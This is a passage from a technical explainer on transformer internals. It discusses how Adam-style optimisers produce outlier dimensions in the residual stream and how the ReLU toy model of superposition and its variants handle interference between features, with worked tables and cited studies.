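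Both rotated models trained as well as the original, so transformers do not need outlier dimensions to perform well. The shared-rotation result shows that the heavy tails follow the axes in which the weights are stored. The independent rotations suggest that large outliers develop only when many layers use the same axes, as in the example where 24 small contributions added up to one large coordinate.

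Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the residual stream's privileged basis to the Adam optimiser, which treats the stream's coordinate axes differently from other directions. They reached this conclusion by elimination, without training a model with another optimiser, and said that some unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

### Changing the optimiser

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient. If the gradients of two weights are 1 and 0.1, SGD changes the first weight ten times as much as the second, whereas Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. Adam's first step therefore always points along a diagonal between the weight axes, so the step depends on which axes we use to describe the weights.

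*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) demonstrates this on a small matrix-fitting task. Rotating the starting weights did not change the matrix that gradient descent fitted, but it changed the one that Adam fitted by about a third of its size. Relabelling the axes or flipping their signs changed neither matrix. Adam thus favours the coordinate axes as a set, but no single axis over the others.

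*From Attention to Activation* tests the optimiser directly in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. It introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's calculation, and rotates the update back. The model keeps its usual axes, but Adam's scaling no longer lines up with them. The table gives the residual stream's excess kurtosis and the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

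| Optimiser | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 137 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 67.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 2.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 0.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 0.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models took eight times as many training steps. *S2D* (2026) summarises earlier work with the same pattern, in which excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed much lower under SGD.

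*From Attention to Activation* attributes the outliers to running averages of either the gradients or their squares. Its results point more specifically to the squares. SGD with momentum, which averages gradients but does not scale each weight's update separately, produced almost no outliers. RMSProp produced many, and it scales each update using a running average of squared gradients without averaging the gradients themselves.

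### Which tokens drive the headline figure

The paper's most striking result, a fall in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 (1,654 to 0.1 in excess kurtosis), applies only to the first token of each text in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, averaged over layers. For all other tokens, excess kurtosis fell from 349 to 0.0.

The full method also changes more than the optimiser. The first token is unusual because attention heads must distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens they can see, and a head with nothing useful to read often puts most of it on the first token. A modified formula, softmax-1, lets a head's weights sum to less than 1. Results for a 130-million-parameter model separate the two changes:

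| Training method | Excess kurtosis, first token | Excess kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention and Adam | 512 | 139 |
| Softmax-1 and Adam | 172 | 141 |
| Standard attention and OrthoAdam | 443 | 17 |
| Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam | 7 | 4 |

OrthoAdam accounts for most of the improvement on ordinary tokens, but improving the first token requires both OrthoAdam and softmax-1. All of these models also used a normalisation with a single learned scale. Restoring separate learned gains for each coordinate raised excess kurtosis to 378 with RMSNorm and 185 with layer normalisation, even with OrthoAdam and softmax-1.

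This complicates the conclusion that normalisation is harmless. Per-coordinate gains depend on the axes under any optimiser, so they may also cause outliers. Elhage and colleagues showed that models trained with Adam develop outliers even without these gains. That doesn't rule out the gains causing outliers under an optimiser that doesn't favour the axes. Adam's scaling is the best-supported cause of outliers on ordinary tokens, but replacing Adam may not be enough to prevent them in a standard architecture.

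Ji and colleagues' results also suggest that the optimiser is not the only factor. Excess kurtosis in their residual transformers was much lower with KL Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales whole matrices instead of single weights, than with AdamW, but it remained high. Activations in transformers without residual connections stayed close to Gaussian under KL Shampoo. It is unclear why the residual models still had heavy tails when Zhou and Bordelon's Muon model did not, though the Muon model's lack of per-coordinate gains might be part of the explanation.

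### Large coordinates that barely vary

*From Attention to Activation* reports that outliers appear in the same coordinates whatever the input, and that the output-projection weights that write to these coordinates are among the largest in the model. This is a form of the alignment in the earlier example. The paper suggests that the outliers are an artefact of the optimiser and do not represent a meaningful feature of the text.

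A model that has learned to use large residual coordinates can still depend on them. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) examines the largest residual coordinate in a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer. Deleting it from the attention layers' input raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70. Replacing it with its average over tokens gave 16.89, so the model relied on the coordinate being large but made little use of its variation between tokens. Deleting it only from the calculation of where to attend gave 280.51, while deleting it only from the content that attention copies gave 16.86. The coordinate therefore seems to work largely as a constant that helps set the attention pattern.

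### Two different departures from a Gaussian

A neuron activation vector and a residual stream vector can have the same excess kurtosis for unrelated reasons. The invented vector with one coordinate 24 times larger than the others has an excess kurtosis of 139, almost the same as that of the neuron activations in Zhou and Bordelon's trained first block.

| | Neuron activations after GELU | Outlier dimensions in the residual stream |
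|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The nonlinearity, often reinforced by learned weights | Training, especially with Adam |
| In an untrained model | Present | Absent |
| Coordinates affected | Every neuron | A small fraction |
| Typical pattern over tokens | Small negative values and a longer positive tail | Large values in the same coordinates whatever the input |
| Can new weights compensate for a rotation? | No | Yes, with a suitable normalisation |

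One way to tell whether high kurtosis comes from a single coordinate or from the whole distribution is to remove the largest coordinate and recompute the per-token kurtosis. In the invented vector, excess kurtosis drops from 139 to about 0. In an untrained GELU layer with standard Gaussian pre-activations, removing the largest of 3,072 activations only lowers it from about 3.1 to 2.9, because the whole distribution is skewed. The test is less clear in a trained layer, where a few neurons may also dominate.

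Per-coordinate statistics help with those cases. A residual coordinate that stays near 50 on every token behaves like neuron 4 in the invented four-token table, so subtracting each coordinate's mean over tokens would remove most of its effect. Subtracting the mean would not remove the heavy tail of a neuron that is usually off and occasionally on.

### Special directions beyond the outliers

The other residual axes may also be slightly special. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched single coordinates of Pythia-160M with those of other language models over 627 sentences. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. They also matched brain recordings and linguistic features slightly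 better than randomly rotated axes did, though a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better.

These results do not show that typical residual coordinates are interpretable. Outlier dimensions could cause some of the difference. If a few coordinates have very high variance, a random rotation mixes them into every axis, which might make the rotated axes too similar to one another to match many different targets.

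Other directions may be special because of how the model uses them, even if they don't lie on a coordinate axis. Obvious candidates are the directions in the final weight matrix, the unembedding. It has one direction for each word or word piece in the vocabulary, and the model scores each by the dot product of its direction with the final residual stream. If we rotate the stream and all the weights, these directions rotate too, so they are consistent with the symmetry argument. They also need not affect the kurtosis of the coordinates.

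In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda argues that the stream is organised around the direction of the token the model is about to predict. This direction is about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the stream varies most. That is weak evidence, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is usually within 2 degrees of perpendicular to any given direction.

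Guda also removed the prediction direction, found the remaining directions of highest variance, and scrambled the residual stream within them as ten models generated text. The output changed after 1.17 tokens on average, compared with 22.86 when random directions were scrambled. Scrambling high-variance directions should do more damage than scrambling random ones regardless, so this does not show that the prediction direction organises them. Guda acknowledges that the random control is imperfect and that nobody has tried anchoring the analysis on other tokens.

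*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) has better controls. Oskin trained models the size of GPT-2 small and found that attention layers write almost perpendicularly to the read-out at every depth. Rotating the vectors that attention copies between tokens 10 degrees towards the read-out increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated vector instead of averaging over several tokens, the ratio was 1.05. The harm therefore seems to come from mixing prediction-related signals from different tokens.

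This is good evidence that the read-out directions matter, though it comes from one model size and only the five of nine training runs that converged. Oskin also aligned two of the models by their read-outs and found that the two models' concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. The read-out may be special in every model, but these results give no reason to expect the rest of the stream to use the same directions across training runs.

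## How the ReLU toy model of superposition removes interference

Features stored in overlapping directions of the residual stream interfere when later layers read them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) gives the best-known account of how a network can handle this interference. Its toy model has a linear bottleneck, like the residual stream, but reads each feature through a separate ReLU, which a real transformer doesn't necessarily do.

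### The bottleneck and the ReLU

The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1, so no feature is ever negative. The model compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. Written out for one feature, the readout is

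x′_i = ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

The hidden vector h has no nonlinearity and no privileged basis. If we replace W with OW for any rotation O, then (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW and the output stays the same. The output does have a privileged basis, with one axis per feature, and the ReLU acts along those axes. Features share the dimensions of h, but each has its own ReLU and bias at the output. In an MLP, by contrast, several features may have to share one neuron and its nonlinearity.

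Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. For a linear model with Gaussian inputs, Elhage and colleagues give the loss as

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The second sum penalises positive and negative overlaps equally, and such a model does best by representing the m most important features at right angles and ignoring the others.

### One active feature

The pentagon from earlier has five directions of length one in two dimensions. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readouts are as follows.

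| Readout | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.5 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 | 0.191 |
| ReLU, bias −0.309 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |

The two negative readouts account for 87 percent of the linear model's error, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Adding a bias of −0.309 sets the two positive readouts to zero too, but it also reduces the true value to 0.691. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the same setup and accordingly describes positive overlaps as the harmful kind.

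Longer directions can make up for the shrinkage. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, a feature with value 1 gives a readout of exactly 1 and no false readouts. Readouts for weaker features are still too low. A value of 0.5 gives 0.28, and anything below 0.31 gives 0.

The best compromise depends on how often each value occurs. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when exactly one feature is active. Minimising it for the pentagon gives a length of about 1.17 and a bias of about −0.28. A feature with value 1 then gives a readout of 1.09, and its two neighbours still give false readouts of 0.14. Leaving this small interference gives a lower loss than silencing every weak feature.

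Chen and colleagues also prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of this loss, where its gradient is zero. With six features in two dimensions, a hexagon has a loss of 0.048, compared with 0.069 for a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature.

### Two active features

The pentagon works less reliably when two features are active at once. Suppose both have value 1, the directions again have length one, and the bias is again −0.309.

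| Active features | Stage | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | Before bias and ReLU | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | Output | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (72° apart) | Before bias and ReLU | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 (72° apart) | Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

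When features 1 and 3 are active, their readouts both fall to zero, and the readout for the inactive feature between them is positive. The squared error is 2.10, slightly worse than the error of 2 that an all-zero output would give.

Elhage and colleagues call negative interference "free" when only one feature is active. An absent feature should have a readout of 0, and the ReLU sets any negative value to 0. If the feature is present, the same interference lowers its readout below the true value, and the ReLU cannot correct the error.

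When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active, the model reads both out exactly. Each adds 0.309 to the other's readout, and the bias subtracts the same amount. The positive interference, which was unwanted when only one feature was active, is helpful here.

### Why the scheme needs sparsity

Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. The next table shows the expected squared error for three ways of handling five equally important features in two dimensions, at different probabilities that a feature is active. Every active feature is assumed to have value 1. For a feature it ignores, the model always outputs the feature's average value.

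| Arrangement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three ignored | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.270 | 0.0297 |
| Four features in two opposite pairs, one ignored | 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.130 | 0.0103 |
| Pentagon, bias −0.309 | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.124 | 0.0056 |

An opposite pair, which Elhage and colleagues call antipodal, represents two features as opposite directions along one line. Their interference is entirely negative, so the model needs no bias and recovers either feature perfectly when it is active alone. If both are active, they cancel and the model recovers neither.

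As features become rarer, the best arrangement changes from two separate features to opposite pairs and then to the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found the same order in trained models with five features of unequal importance. With dense features, the model represented the two most important ones at right angles. At 80 percent sparsity it represented four features in opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it represented all five in a pentagon.

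Even at 90 percent sparsity, when one feature is active, at least one other is also active 34 percent of the time. At 99 percent sparsity this falls to 4 percent, and the case of a single active feature, where the ReLU works best, dominates the loss.

### Larger toy models

The pattern was similar with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20. Superposition began with the less important features and spread to the more important ones as sparsity increased. The changes were often abrupt. In a two-feature version, small changes in sparsity or importance could switch a feature between having its own dimension, sharing one and being ignored. In a comment published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that the boundaries between these outcomes looked quite different with other activation functions.

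To study the geometry, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. They defined the dimensionality of a feature as

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. This measures what fraction of a dimension the feature has to itself. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps with the other four features add up to 1.5, so D is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, or two dimensions divided among five features. The features in the trained models clustered at 2/5 and a few other fractions: 3/4 (tetrahedron), 2/3 (triangle), 1/2 (opposite pair) and 3/8 (square antiprism, a twisted cube). The separate shapes lay in subspaces at right angles to each other, so each feature interfered with only a few others.

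Elhage and colleagues warn that this neatness may be partly peculiar to the toy model. It may also matter little for how the ReLU works. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) analyses a version with very many equally important features and separate matrices for compression and readout. The interference on each feature is then a sum of many small terms and becomes approximately Gaussian, so the loss depends on its overall size and not on the individual overlaps.

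In Cowsik and colleagues' example with 512 features, each active 4.5 percent of the time, the trained model multiplied each feature by about 1.29 and added a bias of about −0.18. Ignoring noise, a feature with value 1 gives a readout of about 1.11, and any value below 0.14 gives 0. The loss is lower despite this distortion because most features are absent on any input, and false readouts of them would otherwise dominate the loss. They also show that replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on each readout separately can improve the loss by at most a constant factor.

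### Features that occur together

The features so far have been independent, but real features are often correlated, and a model can then benefit from placing related ones close together, like features 1 and 2 in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models put correlated features at right angles when there was room and side by side otherwise. Features that never occurred together tended to be opposite each other, where their negative interference does no harm.

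Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of model on real data, with each input recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. In the trained model, "December" contributed to the readout of "Christmas". This interference was partly useful evidence that "Christmas" was present, because the two words tend to appear in the same passages. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

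This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the data lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, a model can instead project onto that subspace with squared weights that add up to only m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 hidden dimensions, the totals would be about 10,000 for filtering and 1,000 for projection. Weight decay therefore favours projection, and Prieto and colleagues found more clustering of related words when they used weight decay. The ReLU still removed the remaining false readouts.

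### A ReLU on the hidden layer

The model described so far cannot tell us whether features will align with neurons, because its hidden layer has none. The variant that Elhage and colleagues used to study this, mentioned earlier, has a second ReLU:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Rotating W now changes the output. For example, two features can no longer share a hidden axis by pointing in opposite directions, because the hidden ReLU sets the negative one to zero before the readout.

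With 10 features and 5 hidden neurons, many neurons represented a single feature when features were active often enough. As sparsity increased, more neurons represented several features, and a single model could contain both kinds of neuron. Even in these mixed models, each feature typically used a particular small set of neurons.

These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, because such small models were hard to optimise. Training also tends to produce models that bypass the hidden ReLU, as described earlier. They can do this without a hidden bias, because a model with enough features can imitate one by averaging over them.

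### Dropout can also make the hidden axes special

Dropout can give the original model's hidden layer special axes even without a nonlinearity in that layer. During training, it sets each hidden coordinate to zero at random with a fixed probability. Because it acts on each coordinate separately, rotating h can change the training loss.

The Alignment Forum post *superposition and dropout* reports an experiment with five features and two hidden dimensions. A model trained with a dropout rate of 0.4 never formed the pentagon. Even at high sparsity, it went no further than opposite pairs, which lay along the hidden axes. This dropout rate also made the reconstructions worse. A rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results for both the feature arrangement and the reconstructions.

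The post suggests that dropout is more likely to damage a feature spread over several coordinates. At a dropout rate of 0.4, a feature on one axis survives intact 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a feature spread equally over two axes. But the feature on one axis is lost completely 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the other, so it isn't obvious from these probabilities which arrangement is better.

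In a simpler linear model, by contrast, dropout can create a privileged basis without drawing features towards its axes. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) shows that dropout adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the fourth powers of the lengths of the hidden units' weight vectors. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the original loss unchanged but can change the penalty, which is smallest when all the weight vectors have equal length. With one input and two hidden units, the best weights lie along the diagonals, as far from the axes as possible.

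Dropout is probably not why large language models have special residual axes, though. As Liu, Bauer and Manning note in *Drop Dropout on Single Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, large models usually train for a single pass over their data, which causes little overfitting, so their developers do not use it.

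## Why interference in the residual stream behaves differently

The ReLU toy model applies a separate ReLU to each feature's readout, which sets negative values to zero. No such function acts on the residual stream. Layers only add vectors to it, and the division in layer normalisation changes a readout's size but not its sign. Negative interference therefore stays in the stream, and its effect depends on the component that reads it.

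When two features are stored in opposite directions, how well each can be recovered depends on the readout. Suppose two independent features share one dimension, so that the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂, and each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of reading this number. A ReLU readout fails only when both features are present. At p = 0.01 it recovers 99 percent of each feature's variance, and the share approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer. The best linear readout recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because it must treat feature 2 as a negative amount of feature 1.

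### The noise from fifty active features

Suppose k features are active, each with value 1 and a random direction of length one in d dimensions. If we read an absent feature i, the result is pure interference:

w_i · r = Σ_j w_i · w_j

where r is the residual stream, w_i is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over the active features. The dot product of two random unit vectors has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The readout therefore has mean 0 and variance k/d.

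With k = 50 active features and GPT-2 small's d = 768, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.26 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The reading for an active feature is 1 plus noise of nearly that size from the other 49. Normalisation scales signal and noise together, so the signal stays about four times the typical noise. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the same 50 features would produce noise of only 0.11.

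The toy model works best when only one feature is active, because no other feature interferes with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) call interference on an absent feature "alternating" and interference between two present features "simultaneous". They argue that simultaneous interference is not a problem for rare, uncorrelated features, since its probability falls with p², where p is the probability that a feature is active. This is true of any given pair, but in a model with 10,000 features, each active on 0.5 percent of tokens, a present feature still has about 50 others active beside it.

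Random directions are close to the best possible arrangement for unrelated features, so assuming them is only slightly pessimistic. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on overlap. For n directions of length one in d dimensions, the squared dot products between different directions add up to at least n(n − d)/d. With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, the total for random directions is only about 8 percent above this minimum.

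Trained models also provide some evidence. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlaps between the unembedding directions of different tokens in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families. The mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/d, as it would be for random directions. The measurement covers only the directions that the last layer reads, and treating each token as one feature is a simplification.

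Noise of 0.26 per readout is far too high to recover every feature linearly. Reading all 10,000 features with plain dot products gives a total squared error of about 650, whereas reporting 0 for every feature gives 50. By Shi and colleagues' formulas, the best linear readout of evenly spread, uncorrelated features would shrink every value to about 8 percent of its size and still leave 92 percent of the variance unexplained. But no component has to recover every feature, and a component that uses one feature can often detect whether it is present.

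The variance k/d is also only an average over random combinations. The typical overlap is 0.036, and if all 50 overlaps had that size and the same sign, they would add up to 1.8, more than the signal. A single linear map that must work for every combination of k features therefore needs a width that grows nearly as k². Shi and colleagues contrast this with sparse optimisation, which works out the active features jointly and needs a width roughly proportional to k. A separate dot product for each feature cannot perform the useful step that *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calls "explaining away", in which evidence for one feature counts for less once other active features account for it.

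### The unembedding

The unembedding is linear, so interference of both signs reaches the token scores, called logits, unchanged.

The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A false contribution of +2 therefore multiplies a token's weight by 7.4, and one of −2 multiplies it by 0.14. If two wrong tokens start with weight 1 each and receive +2 and −2, their combined weight rises from 2 to about 7.5. Negative interference on a wrong token is harmless, or even slightly useful, but it doesn't cancel positive interference on another wrong token. Negative interference on the correct token is harmful because it lowers that token's probability.

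So the softmax restores some of the toy model's asymmetry, but it has no fixed threshold. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the effect of interference on a token's probability depends on how it compares with the interference on competing tokens.

### Attention

An attention head uses the residual stream both to compute how much weight to give each earlier token and to copy information from those tokens. Once the weights are set, the copied information is a weighted average of linear projections of the tokens' streams, so it includes both positive and negative interference. Averaging over many tokens can cancel some of this interference, but it also dilutes a feature that is present on only one of them.

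Attention scores are bilinear because each one multiplies readouts from two tokens. Suppose a head should attend when feature a is present at the current token and feature b is present at the earlier one, and its score is the product of the two readouts. If both features are present, the score is about 1. If only one is present, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.26. If both are absent, the score is the product of two noise terms and has a standard deviation of about 0.065.

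Negative interference can create a false match here, because readouts of −0.5 and −0.5 multiply to give a score of +0.25, the same as two readouts of +0.5. A ReLU on each readout would prevent this, but attention doesn't apply one. Heads in GPT-2 small compare vectors of 64 numbers, so one head could add up 64 such products. If all the features were absent and the noise terms were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 0.52, about half the size of one true match.

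### The next MLP layer

Of the components that read the residual stream, the next MLP layer most resembles the toy model, because each of its neurons adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity. GPT-2 uses GELU as the nonlinearity, which makes a noticeable difference even in the pentagon. The table shows the readouts when only feature 1 is active, with value 1.

| Readout | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 5 | Features 3 and 4 | Total squared error |
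|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.191 |
| ReLU, bias −0.309 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| GELU, no bias | 0.84 | 0.19 | −0.17 | 0.156 |
| GELU, bias −0.309 | 0.52 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.272 |

With the bias, GELU reduces the true value to 0.52 and leaves two false values of about −0.15. The bias halves the error under ReLU but increases it under GELU, mostly because GELU shrinks moderate positive values.

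A GELU neuron can learn to filter out this interference if it needs to. If we make the input weights and bias five times larger and divide the output weights by five, the true value is 0.69 again and the leak practically disappears. This happens because large input weights make GELU behave like ReLU, as described earlier. But we cannot assume that every neuron has learned to do this.

When 50 features are active, choosing a threshold also means trading false activations against missed features. Suppose each of GPT-2 small's 3,072 neurons reads one absent feature and outputs zero for readouts below 0.5. About 77 would still be falsely active. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would leave fewer than one false activation on average, but a feature present with value 1 would then fall below it 35 percent of the time.

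Gated neurons filter out even less interference, because their second input, u, is linear. If the gate value is 4, interference of −0.26 in u becomes about −1.0 in a SwiGLU neuron's activation, so a large gate value can amplify negative interference.

### Interference weights

So far, interference has been described as noise in a readout on one token. It can also be described as unwanted connections in the weights, which exist whether or not the features involved are active. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections interference weights. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

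The idea starts from the toy model's readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each entry of U = WᵀW is the effective connection from one feature to one readout, which Olah and colleagues call a virtual weight. In a model that copies its features, only the diagonal entries should be nonzero. The off-diagonal entries are nonzero because the model has to fit, for example, 100 features into 20 dimensions.

Olah and colleagues offer two definitions:

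1. We optimise the feature-to-feature weights directly, without the narrow bottleneck. The interference weight is the difference between the observed weight and this ideal one.
2. We delete one virtual weight at a time and measure the change in loss. If the loss rises appreciably, the weight is real, and otherwise it is interference. In one of their tests, the cutoff was an increase of 0.0001.

The two definitions can give different results. For example, a model may represent a useful connection too weakly. The shortfall is then interference under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second. Both definitions also take a lot of computation to apply, because the number of virtual weights is the square of the number of features.

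The evidence from a real language model comes from a one-layer transformer that Anthropic researchers analysed in 2023. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in its MLP layer and computed how strongly each feature raises or lowers each token's logit. A feature affects the logits through the MLP output, the residual stream and the unembedding. This path is linear apart from the final normalisation, so no nonlinearity along it can remove accidental connections.

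If a feature writes a random direction of length one into GPT-2 small's residual stream, and the unembedding directions also have length one, its accidental weight on each token has a standard deviation of 0.036. Roughly 140 of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would then have an accidental weight above 0.1. Unless the feature's real weights were considerably larger, many of the tokens it promotes most would have nothing to do with it.

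The one-layer model's weights fit this account in two ways. For a feature that responds to Hebrew text, the histogram of logit weights resembles the toy model's, which has a broad peak of interference weights and a tail of real ones. Plotting the logit weights of two separately trained models against each other also gives a result like the toy version, where interference weights are unrelated between the two models, whereas real weights are clearly positive in both.

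These resemblances are visual, and nobody tested the one-layer model's weights against either definition. Other sources of noise might produce similar plots. Olah and colleagues also had to stop training their first toy model early to get it to match what they had seen.

We can't separate real weights from accidental ones just by ignoring small weights, because their sizes can overlap. This happened with the logit weights of a feature that responds to base64 (a way of writing data as text). A more elaborate toy model, which has 128 features in 16 dimensions and computes a small circuit instead of copying its input, reproduced the overlap. However, the resemblance did not last when training continued to convergence.

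A later study, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gives some support to the claim that interference weights are not useful. It ranks the virtual weights of a toy model with 128 features and deletes those ranked lowest. With the best ranking method, this reduced the loss below that of the intact model. The toy model is small enough for its ideal behaviour to be known, which is not true of a language model.

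### Counting only the active features

The toy model needs a ReLU partly because its loss function penalises every nonzero readout of an absent feature. Without that penalty, superposition no longer requires a nonlinearity.

If 100 feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart. When one feature is active with value 1, a linear readout gives exactly 1 for that feature and 0.998 for each of its neighbours. The squared error over all 100 features is 49, but it is 0 if the loss counts only the active feature. In small experiments with this second kind of loss, linear models have packed dozens of features into two dimensions, in the sense that each feature has the largest readout when it alone is active.

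This shows that the ReLU is not essential to superposition in general. However, whether the packed features are useful depends on what component reads them. A component that picks the largest readout could work with a gap of 0.002, at least without noise, but a neuron with a threshold could not, because it would also respond to dozens of neighbouring features.

The unembedding falls in between. Training rewards a high probability for the correct token, which looks like a loss on one active feature, but the softmax divides by the total over all tokens, so false readouts still raise the loss. To put the correct token 5 logits above its nearest neighbours, the model would have to multiply these readouts by about 2,500. I think the experiment is a useful warning about how much the toy model's conclusions depend on its loss, but its problem is far easier than the one a transformer has to solve.

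### When overlap helps

The k/d calculation assumes that overlaps are unrelated to which features occur together. If they are related, a linear reader can do much better than the calculation suggests. For example, if two features always occur together with value 1 and share a single direction of length 0.71, each contributes 0.5 to its own readout and 0.5 to the other's, so both readouts are exactly 1. Half of each readout is interference, and removing it would leave 0.5 instead of the correct value of 1.

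Prieto and colleagues generalise this for a linear autoencoder. If the data lie in a subspace no larger than the bottleneck, the interference on feature i at the optimum is

(1 − |w_i|²) f_i

which is proportional to the feature's own value. Real text only approximately fits this condition, so some error remains.

Their model of word occurrences in Wikipedia reconstructs "Beatles" very poorly when the word is presented alone, but well in real passages, where related words supply much of the readout. In 81 percent of the validation passages containing "Beatles", the interference improved the reconstruction. For the months of the year, a linear decoder recovered 98 percent of the variance even though no two of the twelve directions were at right angles.

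In a version with 800 hidden dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the study's standard, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. These proportions may be quite different in a transformer, because the models in the study do not predict text and their input records only which words appear in a passage.

Training can also reduce interference by separating features that occur together, as in the small correlated models described earlier. Elhage and colleagues found the same separation in a larger toy model within each of two groups of correlated features, even when the model as a whole was in superposition. If language models do the same, the 50 features active on a given token may interfere with one another less than random directions would.

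Large overlaps would then fall mainly between features that rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues found this pattern with two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. The virtual weights between groups varied more than those within them, and some were very negative. This is harmless in the toy model, but a linear readout of a feature in the inactive group would still give a large negative value.

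Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose measuring the effective interference between two features as the dot product of their directions, times the fraction of inputs on which both are active, times the average product of their values on those inputs. If both features have value 1 whenever they are active, a dot product of 0.5 and joint activity on one token in 10,000 give an interference of 0.00005. A dot product of 0.05 and joint activity on one token in ten give 0.005, 100 times as much.

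They applied the measure to sparse autoencoders trained on activations from Pythia-160M and found both positive and negative interference. They call positive values "constructive" in a narrower sense than Prieto and colleagues do, meaning that the two contributions increase the size of the reconstruction but don't necessarily make it more accurate. The most constrained autoencoder architectures learned directions with less overlap between features that were active together, so the measured interference partly reflects the autoencoder's design and not just the language model.

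### What the output ReLU stands for

The toy model applies its ReLU to the output, not to the linear hidden vector h, which Elhage and colleagues suggest as an analogue of word embeddings or the residual stream. They add the ReLU because a real network applies an activation function when it uses its features to compute something. On this interpretation, each output ReLU stands for a neuron in a later MLP layer, and negative interference becomes harmless only after that neuron applies its ReLU.

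This is a good defence for MLP layers. A neuron with a negative bias and input weights that point along a feature's direction does what the toy readout does, especially if the weights are large enough to make GELU behave like ReLU. The defence doesn't apply to the unembedding, the information that attention copies, or attention scores. It also depends on having a separate neuron for each feature, which a language model may not have.

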